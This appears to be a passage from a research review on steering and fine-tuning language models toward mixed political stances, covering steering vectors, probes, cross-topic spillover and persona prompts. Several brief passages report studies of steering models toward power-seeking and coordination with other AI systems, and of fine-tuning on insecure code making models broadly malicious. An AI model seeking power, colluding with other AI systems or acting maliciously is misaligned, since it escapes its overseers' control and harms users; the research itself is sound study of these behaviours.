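
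Nearly half of the votes in the main test were ties, so the shifts are subtle. Human annotators judged 240 of the comparisons and agreed with DeepSeek on 70 percent of them. On the requested value, they chose the steered answer 33 percent of the time with the correction and 15 percent without it. On the other values, the rates were 14 and 12 percent. By the human judgments, then, the correction mainly increased emphasis on the requested value, while by DeepSeek's it mainly reduced emphasis on the others. The two measures are not quite comparable, because the human figures do not count ties as half.

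Testing the method on emphasis also makes it look better than testing it on political stances might. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so a paragraph on social justice leaves less room for technology, and emphasis on the other values falls almost automatically. Supporting gun control doesn't leave less room for opposing abortion restrictions, so spillover between stances could be harder to suppress than spillover between topics.

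One of the failures probably comes from a reversed vector. With principal components, corrected steering towards social justice had a net effect of −5.4, and Pan and colleagues conclude that this vector carried too little of the value. But its cosines with the other three vectors were all negative (−0.22, −0.40 and −0.66), whereas the same cosines were positive for both kinds of mean-difference vector, those from all the questions and those from a single pair of prompts. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the vector may have pointed away from social justice, and flipping it would make all three cosines positive. Reversing the guns or abortion vector by mistake would turn a request for a mixed stance into a request for a consistent one.

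### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The condition numbers of 1.9 and 24.4 come from the same model and questions, but the largest cosine between the vectors for two values was 0.21 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. Whether the four values look entangled therefore depends heavily on how researchers make the vectors.

These mean-difference vectors overlap because Pan and colleagues subtracted a neutral prompt each time. Every persona makes the model more opinionated, so every vector contains that change as well as something specific to its value. If every vector has the same share of its squared length along one common direction, and the rest is perpendicular to everything else, the cosine between any two vectors equals that share. The average cosine between the four values was about 0.69, so under these assumptions roughly 70 percent of each vector's squared length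 comes from the general shift toward being opinionated. Xu and Sun found the same problem with their two ethical theories.

Subtracting one such vector from another removes their common part. A mixed request therefore needs large steering strengths, because only the small parts specific to each vector remain. Vectors that contrast conservative with liberal prompts contain less of the common part, so any remaining overlap between the guns and abortion vectors would be better evidence of a shared ideology.

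Each probe instead learned to distinguish questions that involve a value from questions that do not, so its labels described the question rather than the answer. A probe that recognises questions about fairness need not point towards answers that argue for fairness. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a value's probe and its mean-difference vector was between 0.01 and 0.09, so the two were almost perpendicular.

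The choice of texts only partly explains why the best directions for steering and detection differ. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison with the same texts for both, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detection direction was. They attribute this to the best probe tilting away from the mean difference to cancel noise. The tilt helps detection, but moving along the tilted direction doesn't necessarily change the model's answers.

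In the earlier example of party and formality, the best probe was x₁ − 0.935x₂, where only x₁ carried information about party and x₂ recorded formality. Steering along this probe would also make the text less formal. The component of the push that changes party would be only 73 percent as long as the whole push.

Sadeghi and Becker compared steering with probes to steering with the mean difference, holding the side effects on neutral text constant. For truthfulness, the best probe separated true from false answers almost perfectly but changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. They studied only single directions and no political concepts, but their results suggest that finding nearly perpendicular probes for guns and abortion would not show that the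 two can be steered separately.

Pan and colleagues' results only partly support their description of probe directions as causally inert. The probes had next to no effect in the 8B model, but in the 3B model their net effect was 5.8, almost the same as that of the uncorrected mean differences. A direction that detects a value may not steer it, so researchers have to test each one.

### Requests for more than one value

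Pan and colleagues requested one value at a time in their main experiment, but they also tried six requests that gave equal weight to two, three or all four values, with 100 questions for each. For the five requests that left out at least one value, the average net effect was −2.6 with naive steering and 1.9 with the correction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also measured how well the overall pattern of emphasis matched the request, on a scale from −1 to 1. This score rose from −0.30 with naive steering to 0.28 with the correction.

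The correction did worse than naive steering when the request combined technology with duties to future generations, whose directions had a cosine of 0.76. The gap was larger in a separate test of social justice and future generations, which had a cosine of 0.87. The net effect in that test was 15.5 with naive steering and 3.5 with the correction. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the formula separating two directions that the request is meant to move together.

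That account doesn't fit the strengths that their published cosines imply. The formula gives positive strengths of about 1.1 for technology and 1.8 for future generations, but −2.1 for social justice, which was supposed to stay unchanged. The problem comes from keeping social justice fixed, because it overlaps heavily with both requested values and the formula has to cancel most of the movement it would otherwise make.

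Steering the user's persona on guns and abortion while holding immigration, taxes and religion fixed could require a much longer steering vector than steering on guns and abortion alone. If the other issues don't matter to the user, it is better to leave their vectors out of D than to include them with a weight of zero.

For requests that named a single value, corrected steering reduced quality only slightly. GPT-4o rated the fluency of unsteered answers at 4.16 out of 5, naive answers at 3.98 and corrected ones at 4.00. But a one-line instruction to emphasise the value worked about as well, with a net effect of 16.9 against 14.0 for corrected steering, a difference that could be due to chance. On a smaller set of questions, the instruction's net effect ranged from 12.6 to 29.2 across three wordings.

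Combining the instruction with the corrected vectors at half the steering strength worked better than either method alone, reaching 27.7 at about the same text quality as corrected steering. For requests that covered several values, the instruction matched the requested pattern more closely than steering did, with a score of 0.58. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a stronger result for personality, where explicit cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. A prompt can therefore produce combinations that are hard to reach by steering, although it provides no direct way to set a ratio such as 70 to 30.

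### Pushing one trait up and another down

Pan and colleagues did not test requests with negative weights. Their formula allows weights such as (1, −1), but whether the model would follow them is untested. In the closest experiment, which steered toward social justice alone, the steered answers won 60.5 percent of comparisons on that value and only 37.2 percent on the other three. Much of this trade-off could have come from the limited room in each answer.

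Two studies of personality tried to increase one trait while reducing another. In *PERSONA*, subtracting a "compassionate" vector from an "outgoing" one kept the model's extraversion high and lowered its agreeableness. This was an easy case because the vectors for different personality dimensions were mostly close to perpendicular. Still, some traits barely changed even when steered alone. Steering towards self-interest raised its score only from 8 to 13 out of 100, and doubling the steering strength raised it to 21, probably because safety training works against it. A model with a strong trained lean on guns or abortion could be similarly hard to steer, whatever the angle between the two directions.

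Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, worked with a harder pair of attributes, warmth and sycophancy, whose vectors point in similar directions. They wanted a therapy chatbot to be warm without being sycophantic, so they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards more warmth and less sycophancy, separately and together.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
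|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by setting each trait | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Adding the two vectors changed warmth by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The sycophancy vector lowered warmth by 35 points and the warmth vector raised it by 4.5. Together, these effects predict a score of 31, and the actual score was 30. The mixed request failed on warmth because the sycophancy vector's side effect was nearly eight times as large as the warmth vector's intended effect.

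For the last row, Ogasawara and colleagues write the activation as a weighted sum of the trait vectors plus a remainder, then set each weight to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. An activation that already has the right weights stays the same, and any other changes only as much as it needs to. This recovered 13 points of warmth without any loss on sycophancy, but the model still ended up 18.5 points colder than it began.

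The method controls how much of each vector the activation contains, not how far the activation moves along each direction, so it leaves some of the overlap that Pan and colleagues' correction removes. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, raising the weight on the first by 1 still moves the activation 0.8 units along the second. This overlap may account for some of the remaining interference.

Control over both traits was still possible at a higher cosine. The same researchers steered tendencies to seek power and to coordinate with other AI systems, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. With power-seeking held low, moving from the least to the most coordination changed the model's score by 0.60 with added vectors and by 1.97 with their method. With power-seeking held high, the changes were 1.80 and 2.57. The traits remained linked under their method, but holding power-seeking low no longer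 removed most of the control over coordination.

Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that the trouble with warmth comes partly from the data. When they plotted their training examples by warmth and sycophancy, they found almost none that were warm but not sycophantic, even though they had written the examples to show one trait at a time. The two vectors therefore came from texts in which the traits rarely appeared apart. Examples about guns and abortion could have the same problem if conservative arguments on the two issues usually share a tone.

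One way around this is to extract a vector for the combination itself. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) does this for a personality with several features, then measures how much of the resulting vector the single-feature vectors can explain. For the user's persona, researchers could contrast texts that favour both gun control and abortion restrictions with texts that oppose both. If the resulting vector lay mostly in the plane of the separate gun and abortion vectors, adding those two at the right strengths could reproduce it. If it lay mostly outside that plane, no choice of strengths could reproduce it, and failing to reach the mixed stance by adding the two vectors would be little evidence of whether the model can express it.

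## Fine-tuning on one topic and the shift on others

Steering can only push a model along directions that researchers have already found. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of example answers, isn't limited to those directions. It can adjust billions of weights, so in principle it could change a model's answers about guns without changing its answers about abortion. In practice, training on one topic has often shifted answers on other topics too, sometimes by as much as on the trained topic.

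### Six topics, trained one at a time

The finding goes back to Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They built IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, using Pew Research survey items as examples, and then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each.

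Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on up to about 1,000 answers that shared one topic and one political leaning, after removing questions that touched on any of the other five topics. GPT-4 labelled the new models' answers as left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-wing answers minus the share of left-wing ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the effects of fine-tuning on right-wing answers about crime and guns.

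| Topic of the question | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | 0.86 | −0.11 | 0.92 |
| Economy | −0.66 | 0.27 | −0.78 | 0.80 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.02 | −0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.35 | −0.85 | 0.34 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| Science | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.52 | 0.50 |

GPT-3.5 ended up on the right on every topic. Llama 2 shifted much less uniformly. Its score on the economy rose by as much as its score on guns, but its scores on immigration and science didn't change. On gender and sexuality, the closest topic to abortion in the dataset, 52 percent of its answers were still left-wing and 18 percent were right-wing. So this model had a mixed stance, though the reverse of the one the user wants.

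For a user who wants a model to support both gun control and abortion restrictions, the closest run is right-wing training on gender. It raised Llama 2's gender score from −0.78 to 0.34, but it also raised the gun score from −0.06 to 0.18, a small move away from the gun control stance the user wants. The economy score rose by 1.25, more than the gender score did. Right-wing training on immigration instead lowered the gun score to −0.25, because many of the right-wing answers about guns became neutral. Under the strong hypothesis, in which a single number sets the model's stance on everything, the gun score shouldn't have fallen.

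Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 on only a hundred right-wing answers about gender clearly shifted its answers on the economy and race. A thousand such answers still had an effect when mixed with about 50 times as many ordinary examples.

The test probably exaggerates the shifts. The prompt asked for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which encouraged models that would normally stay neutral to pick a side. Before training, Llama 2 split almost evenly between left and right on immigration and hardly ever gave a neutral answer. The models might also have learned only partisan phrases that GPT-4 recognises. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave them the Political Compass and used that test's own scoring. Left-wing training moved both models towards the libertarian left and right-wing training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whichever topic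 the training covered.

### Neurons that all six topics share

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for the cause of this shift. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models of three to eight billion parameters on IdeoINST, making a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model for each topic. Then they compared the two versions neuron by neuron. A neuron here is one of the numbers computed in a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

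Both versions read the same questions and answers. If aᵢ(j) is the activation of neuron i at token j, and the answers contain N tokens in total, the neuron's score is

Sᵢ = √( (1/N) Σⱼ (aᵢ(j) in the right-wing version − aᵢ(j) in the left-wing version)² )

A neuron that behaves identically in both versions scores zero. For each topic, Zhang and colleagues listed the neurons that scored above a cut-off of 5 percent. They called the neurons on all six lists "general political neurons" and the remaining ones on each list "topic-specific". The general ones made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and the topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent.

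The two figures add up to 5 percent, apparently because of the cut-off, so they don't measure how much of a model deals with politics. The split between them is more interesting because about 87 percent of the neurons on a typical list also appear on the other five, whereas six random lists of this length would share almost no neurons.

That overlap may not be entirely political. The score doesn't account for how much a neuron normally varies, and most of the selected neurons are in the top layers. Neurons with large activations could appear on all six lists because any fine-tuning changes them a lot. Comparing two models trained on different non-political styles would show how many of the 4.35 percent are related to ideology.

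The name "topic-specific" is also misleading, because Zhang and colleagues remove from each topic's list only the neurons that all six topics share. A neuron that matters for guns, gender and race but not for science therefore counts as specific to each of the first three. The label would hide any link between just two topics, such as guns and gender.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the neurons affect the answers. They recorded the chosen neurons' activations in a right-wing version of the model and copied them into the original model while it answered the same question. Patching the general neurons moved the answers to the right on all six topics. Patching a topic's own neurons moved the answers on that topic a lot and on the others a little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small shifts come from overlap between topics in the dataset, but neurons shared by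 two to five topics would have the same effect. Either way, the pattern matches the middle hypothesis, which predicts a large shared component and a smaller one for each issue.

### Freezing the shared neurons

If the general neurons spread the shift from one topic to others, fine-tuning that can't change them should affect other topics less. Zhang and colleagues tested this with InhibitFT, which repeats the right-wing fine-tuning but freezes the general neurons' output weights by setting their gradients to zero. They measured spillover as the root-mean-square change in the scores of the five untrained topics.

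In Llama 3.1 8B, spillover across the six training topics averaged 0.63 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.42 with InhibitFT. Freezing randomly chosen neurons gave an average of 0.69. InhibitFT reduced spillover most for training on crime, from 0.85 to 0.43, and least for science, from 0.55 to 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20 percent. In three of the four models, this corresponds to a drop of about 0.2 points on their scale. Relative to the original spillover, the reduction was between 33 and 40 percent, so the method works better than a reader would assume from the 20 percent average.

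Still, more than half of the spillover remained. Freezing a neuron's output weights doesn't freeze its activation, because training can still change the attention layers and other parts of the model that feed into it. Freezing more neurons didn't consistently reduce spillover. With training on crime, spillover in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.61 at a cut-off of 2.5 percent, 0.43 at 5 percent and 0.70 at 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues think that a looser cut-off separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But loosening the cut-off only adds neurons to the frozen set, so the ones that helped at 5 percent were still frozen at 25 percent. The larger set may have included neurons that training needed for a narrow change, which forced the change into other parts of the model that all topics use.

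The scoring adds some noise to these results. GPT-4o-mini had to label every answer either left or right, so a slight change in a balanced answer could count as a complete change of side.

### Two hundred answers about economics

GPT-4 was instructed to make the leaning of each IdeoINST answer recognisable without naming it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) asked whether drier material has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in academic prose. One version of the answers favoured free markets, a second favoured redistribution, and a third was balanced. For example, when the question was about the best tax base, the first version discussed the inefficiency of taxing capital and the second discussed the concentration of wealth.

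The researchers then asked about subjects that the training data didn't cover. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the table shows the change from the original model.

| Subject | Right-wing training | Left-wing training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (new questions) | −0.23 | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
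| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

As in Llama 2, views on an untrained subject could shift more than views on the trained one. Everyday preferences about food and holidays also shifted, though less than political views did. Answers to the negative controls, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, so fine-tuning wasn't just disturbing every answer. When the right-wing version was asked open questions, such as what it thought of immigrants or Jewish people, a judge called 28 percent of its answers extreme, compared with none of the original model's.

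Using GPT-4.1 to judge versions of itself is risky, so Graham and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They measured how much closer a model's answers were to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The difference was 0.047 for the original model, 0.008 after right-wing training and 0.072 after left-wing training. On a 2020 survey about guns, the left-wing and right-wing versions were 0.24 apart, compared with 0.14 on economic inequality. On race they were almost identical. These gaps partly depend on how far apart the parties are on each survey, but they show, without relying on a model as judge, that training on economics can shift a model's answers about gun policy.

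The balanced data moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues infer that "balanced" economics still has right-wing implications compared with the original model. A simpler reading is that the model started a little left of centre and learned to be neutral, since its score on new economics questions went from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint. The tone of the training answers also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style without changing their content, the model's score moved by no more than 0.04 on any subject.

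The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 12B, where right-wing training shifted the average 0.04 to the right and left-wing training shifted it 0.09 to the left. Balanced training shifted it 0.06 to the right, more than right-wing training did. The order was as expected in a forced-choice test without a judge, so I would not read much into such small differences between judged scores.

### The same examples in a prompt

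Graham and colleagues also gave the original GPT-4.1 a prompt with five of the training examples and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, the prompt shifted the answers about as much as training did, by −0.22 with right-wing examples and +0.22 with left-wing ones.

On the ten other political and cultural subjects, left-wing examples in the prompt shifted the answers by 0.15 on average, not far below the 0.20 from left-wing training. Right-wing examples shifted them by only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.21 from right-wing training, and on criminal justice right-wing examples moved the answers 0.11 to the left.

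Graham and colleagues conclude that a prompt shows the direction in which a model's views will shift and that fine-tuning amplifies the shift. That fits the left-wing case, but the right-wing prompt showed almost none of the shift that appeared after training. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 took a mixed stance, arguing from the right on economics and keeping roughly its usual views on everything else, even though the prompt told it to apply the same values to other topics. Its economic views could therefore change without its other views changing, so the link that appeared after right-wing training came from how training changed the model.

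The researchers reduced the shift on other subjects by mixing the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The average shift halved after left-wing training. After right-wing training, it was only 0.02, with clear effects on just two of the ten subjects. If the model keeps its trained stance on economics with this mix, adding unrelated examples may be a simple way to keep training on guns from changing a model's stance on abortion.

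### Shifts that are neither left nor right

Fine-tuning can move a model to the right on some subjects and to the left on others. Graham and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4.1 on the musical opinions of a classical music snob. It moved 0.19 to the right on personal relationships, but 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.10 to the left on non-Western politics. Another version, trained to prefer country music in the voice of a conservative working-class American, moved to the right on all ten subjects.

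*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) used even simpler data. Terry fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just under 100 examples in which the model named its favourite sports team. One version always chose teams from coastal states, and the other always chose Southern teams. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. He then asked both to rate their support for nine political items, such as abortion and the Second Amendment, from 0 to 9.

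Both versions changed a great deal, but in much the same way. Each expressed more support than the original model for the Second Amendment, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. Both often rated their support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 0, compared with 5 for the original.

The fine-tuned models' apparent mixed stance may not be a stance at all. The original model put nearly all its probability on one number for most questions, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs widely. When Terry asked them to explain their more radical ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. One version rated gay marriage at 1 but said in some of its explanations that the answer should have been 9. Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or that they had simply learned to voice opinions, since every training example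 did so. Training on a neutral preference, such as a favourite colour, would help separate these effects from any specific to sports or regions.

### A shared direction or an inferred person

Fine-tuning on one topic may shift a model's stance on others because a shared direction is the easiest thing for training to change. Suppose the model's stance on issue k is a·s + b·tₖ, where s is a component shared by all issues and tₖ is specific to issue k. A small training step on issue 1 changes s in proportion to a, and t₁ in proportion to b. With a step size of η, the stance on issue 1 moves by η(a² + b²) and the stance on every other issue moves by ηa². If a is twice b, the other issues move 80 percent as far as the trained one. The training examples neither require nor prevent this shift.

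The other explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as learning to simulate many characters and then settling on one as its assistant through further training. Each training answer is evidence about who that assistant is. This could explain why training on nineteenth-century bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states. Similarly, an answer in favour of gun control is evidence of a liberal writer, and liberal writers usually support abortion rights.

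Suppose the model treats 40 percent of writers as liberal on both guns and abortion, 40 percent as conservative on both, and 10 percent as holding each of the two mixtures. Training it to support gun control rules out the writers who oppose it. Of those left, 80 percent support abortion rights, up from 50 percent before training, so the model's answers on abortion also move left.

The general neurons that Zhang and colleagues found fit the first explanation best. A result from Graham and colleagues, who asked their economics models about physical directions, also fits it best. The right-wing version became more likely to turn right at a fork and to choose starboard over port, while the left-wing version became more likely to turn left. Neither changed its preference between east and west. Believing in free markets is no reason to turn right at a fork, but a push along a direction that also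 represents the word "right" could have this effect. Graham and colleagues note that the effect may be shallow.

The classical music snob fits the second explanation better, because the shifts matched a recognisable character even though they crossed the left–right line. It is less clear which explanation fits the sports teams, because the two versions should have moved apart if the model had inferred a typical fan from each region. But a team's name is weak evidence about anyone's politics, while the country music data gave the model a whole way of talking from which to infer a character.

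Some evidence fits both accounts. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a trained trait's rate in a new domain is often linearly related to its rate in the trained domain, once both rates are converted to positions on a bell curve. Marks and colleagues point to inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour. Training a model to write insecure code tends to make it malicious in unrelated ways, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code. On their account, code written on request is weak evidence about the writer's character. But the request may also have already moved the activations most of the way along the shared direction, leaving less for training to change.

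Both explanations draw on research into that kind of broad misbehaviour, which may be less stable than it seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on response length. It also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. Length is less likely to explain the economics results, since left-wing and right-wing answers to the same questions, in the same style, moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions. However, length could still affect which neurons a method like Zhang and colleagues' selects.

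### What each explanation predicts for mixed training data

None of the four political studies trained a model on a mixed stance. If researchers fine-tuned a model on answers that support both gun control and abortion restrictions, both explanations predict that it would learn the combination. They differ on what would happen to its answers on other issues, such as taxes.

In the shared-direction model, the two halves of the data push s in opposite directions and cancel out, so only the components for guns and abortion change, and the stance on taxes stays the same. But learning is slower. When a is twice b, each step moves the stance on guns only a fifth as far as training on guns alone would. Steering has the same problem at a cosine of 0.8, but training can make up for it with more steps.

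If the model infers what kind of person wrote the data, the examples rule out both consistent groups and leave the 10 percent of writers who hold this mixture of views. They are rare, but a few hundred examples should be plenty of evidence for them. The model would then answer other questions as those writers do. For example, if it infers a Catholic who wants the state to protect life, it might start to oppose the death penalty and support aid to the poor, although neither topic appears in the training data.

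A shift on other issues wouldn't settle the matter, because a model can have more than one shared direction. For example, training on this mixture could push the model along a liberty–authority direction and change its answers on drug laws too. A better test would train a second model on the opposite mixture, gun rights with abortion rights. If the views are linked by one or more shared directions, small amounts of training on the two mixtures should shift other issues by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions. If each model instead infers a kind of person who holds its mixture of views, the shifts need not be opposite. The first model might come to resemble a Catholic and the second a libertarian, and both could end up opposing the death penalty.

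## Asking a model to play someone with mixed views

The most direct way to get a mixed stance is to describe it in the prompt. This doesn't require finding a direction or changing any weights, so the answers show what a model can express regardless of how its activations are arranged. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) made the first measurement of this kind in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They gave seven models personas whose traits rarely occur together, such as a political liberal who wants higher military spending, and counted how often the models' answers matched the position in the prompt.

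### A label and a position that conflict

Each persona combined a group label with one position on an issue. Liu and colleagues took the positions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared how often two groups, such as liberals and conservatives, chose answers near each end of the scale. They kept 20 political positions that divided the groups sharply, and did the same for race and gender. A persona is congruous if the label makes the position more likely among the people surveyed, and incongruous if it makes the position less likely.

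The study excluded positions that fewer than 5 percent of a group held, so every incongruous persona describes a real minority. Mixed views are common. In the survey used for the political positions, 44.5 percent of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

The models wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then compared each statement with the requested position and its opposite, and chose the one the statement was more likely to support. The steerability score is the percentage of statements for which GPT-4 chose the requested position. GPT-4's choices agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

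Incongruous personas scored 9.7 points lower on average. The gap was 16.6 points for politics, 7.9 for race and 4.7 for gender. The table shows the political scores.

| Model | Position only | With a matching label | With a conflicting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 95.1 | 94.1 | 78.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 92.0 | 93.4 | 78.7 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 81.5 |
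| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 92.4 | 93.5 | 69.5 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 85.7 | 86.3 | 75.6 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 86.2 | 90.0 | 63.8 |
| Average | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |

A matching label raised the average by less than a point, while a conflicting one lowered it by nearly 16. So a user who wants the model to play someone who supports both gun control and abortion restrictions will probably get better results by naming the two positions than by asking for "a liberal who opposes abortion". But a position on guns may also work as a label, because it suggests a party. Liu and colleagues never paired two issues, and none of their political positions was about guns or abortion.

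In the Tülu family, the gap was smaller in the larger model, at about 10 points with 70 billion parameters compared with about 25 with 7 billion. In Llama 2 Chat it was about 15 points at both sizes. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed about one time in six when there was a conflicting label and almost never when there wasn't. Its statements also varied much less than those of the other models.

The gap tended to be larger for positions that divided the two groups in the survey more sharply. This division accounted for about a third of the variation between positions. The models' own answers to the survey questions hardly predicted which positions they could express, so their existing opinions are a poor explanation for the failures.

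### What the score leaves out

GPT-4 scored only the position, so a model asked to be a liberal who wants a larger military could get full marks by writing as an ordinary conservative. A high score therefore shows that a model can override a political label, but not that it can express both parts of a mixed stance.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. GPT-4 had to pick one of the two positions even if a statement expressed the liberal half of the persona and didn't mention the military. Liu and colleagues found that many disagreements between GPT-4 and the human raters involved statements only weakly related to the position.

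Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, told 13 models a user's political type, the user's opinion on a policy, or both. Some models shifted more towards the opinion, and others more towards what the political type suggested. Giving both generally moved the answers less than the sum of their separate effects. This is only indirect evidence about personas, because accommodating a conservative user is different from playing a conservative.

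### Training on atypical survey respondents

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) presents QuirkyMind, a method intended to train models to overcome this weakness. The model reads the backstory of a real Pew respondent and predicts how that person answered multiple-choice questions. An answer is incongruous if it is unlikely for someone with that backstory, as when a climate activist opposes phasing out coal, saying the grid needs it. By this definition 61 percent of the cases were incongruous, so the term covers a lot of ordinary disagreement as well as mixtures of left-wing and right-wing views.

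The method represents the person both as the text of the backstory and as one vector from a separate model that summarises sentences. A small network converts the vector into artificial tokens, which the language model receives along with the text. Over several rounds of questions, training alternates between pulling the model's internal state towards the vector for the person's true answer and away from those for the other options, and making the true answer more probable as text. A final stage adapts the model to the task through small added matrices.

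Average accuracy over seven topics rose from 28.8 to 40.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 28.1 to 37.6 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 27.4 to 38.9 percent in an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The largest gain was on politics, where Llama's accuracy rose from 13.8 to 48.4 percent.

I would not put much weight on the political result. All three untrained models scored exactly 13.8 percent, and Mistral rose to 47.2 after training. With a shorter version of the method, Llama and Qwen each averaged 30.5 with a standard deviation of 23.6, which is what one run at 13.8 and another at 47.2 would give. Different models probably got the same two scores because each run gave nearly the same answer to everyone, and training sometimes switched it to a more common answer. The Llama figures are also inconsistent, since its scores after training of 17.9 percent for congruous cases and 12.3 percent for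 incongruous ones cannot average to the overall 48.4.

Before training, the models scored only 0.2 to 1.7 points lower on incongruous cases than on congruous ones. Training raised Mistral's score by 12.1 points on congruous cases and 11.4 on incongruous ones, so it didn't help specifically with incongruity. The small initial gap doesn't show that the models handled incongruous cases well, because their scores were often close to chance. In the published examples, the backstory gives little more than the person's ideology and income, so an untrained model has to guess the unusual opinion. The task is easier when a user states both opinions.

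Chu and colleagues also sorted about 400 errors by type. In 12.5 percent of them, a persona with conflicting views, such as social liberalism and support for military spending, turned into a consistent one. They suggest that such mixtures are rare in the training data and that their own training objective may penalise contradictions. They attribute another 26.5 percent to compressing a backstory into one short vector, which keeps the person's broad political orientation but loses the exceptions. Both explanations are consistent with a dominant left–right direction, but Chu and colleagues inferred them from the errors and did not look for such a direction. The most common error, at 36 percent, was a persona that faded as the conversation went on, which can happen to consistent personas too.

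### Mixed quadrants on the Political Compass

The libertarian-right and authoritarian-left quadrants of the Political Compass are mixed by the standard of US left–right politics. Debevc and colleagues asked eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to answer as someone from each quadrant, using 300 prompt configurations across 14 languages. They measured the share of answers that matched the requested direction on each axis, which would be 50 percent by chance.

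The table averages their results over seven models, excluding the smallest Gemma model, which answered at chance whatever the persona. The "no persona" columns show how often the same models' ordinary answers already pointed that way.

| Persona | Economic, no persona | Economic, with persona | Social, no persona | Social, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 62% | 70% | 63% | 79% |
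| Authoritarian right | 38% | 62% | 37% | 67% |
| Libertarian right | 38% | 68% | 63% | 63% |
| Authoritarian left | 62% | 74% | 37% | 48% |

The mixed personas did at least as well as the consistent ones on economic questions and fell short only on social questions. The libertarian-right persona did not move the social answers from where they were with no persona. The authoritarian-left persona moved them 11 points towards authority, not enough to reach the halfway mark.

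The persona's economic label affected the social answers more than its social label affected the economic answers. Changing "left" to "right", with the social label unchanged, moved the social answers 16 to 19 points towards authority. Changing "libertarian" to "authoritarian" moved the economic answers only about 5 points, and to the left, although authority is usually paired with the right.

Refusals don't explain the shortfall, since a phrase detector found them in only 0.04 percent of the models' written explanations for authoritarian-left answers to social questions. Some of the answers suggest the questionnaire is partly responsible. Gemma 3 27B, playing an authoritarian leftist, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. Many authoritarian communists would say the same, but the compass scores that answer as libertarian. The model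 also rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation, which fits the role less well.

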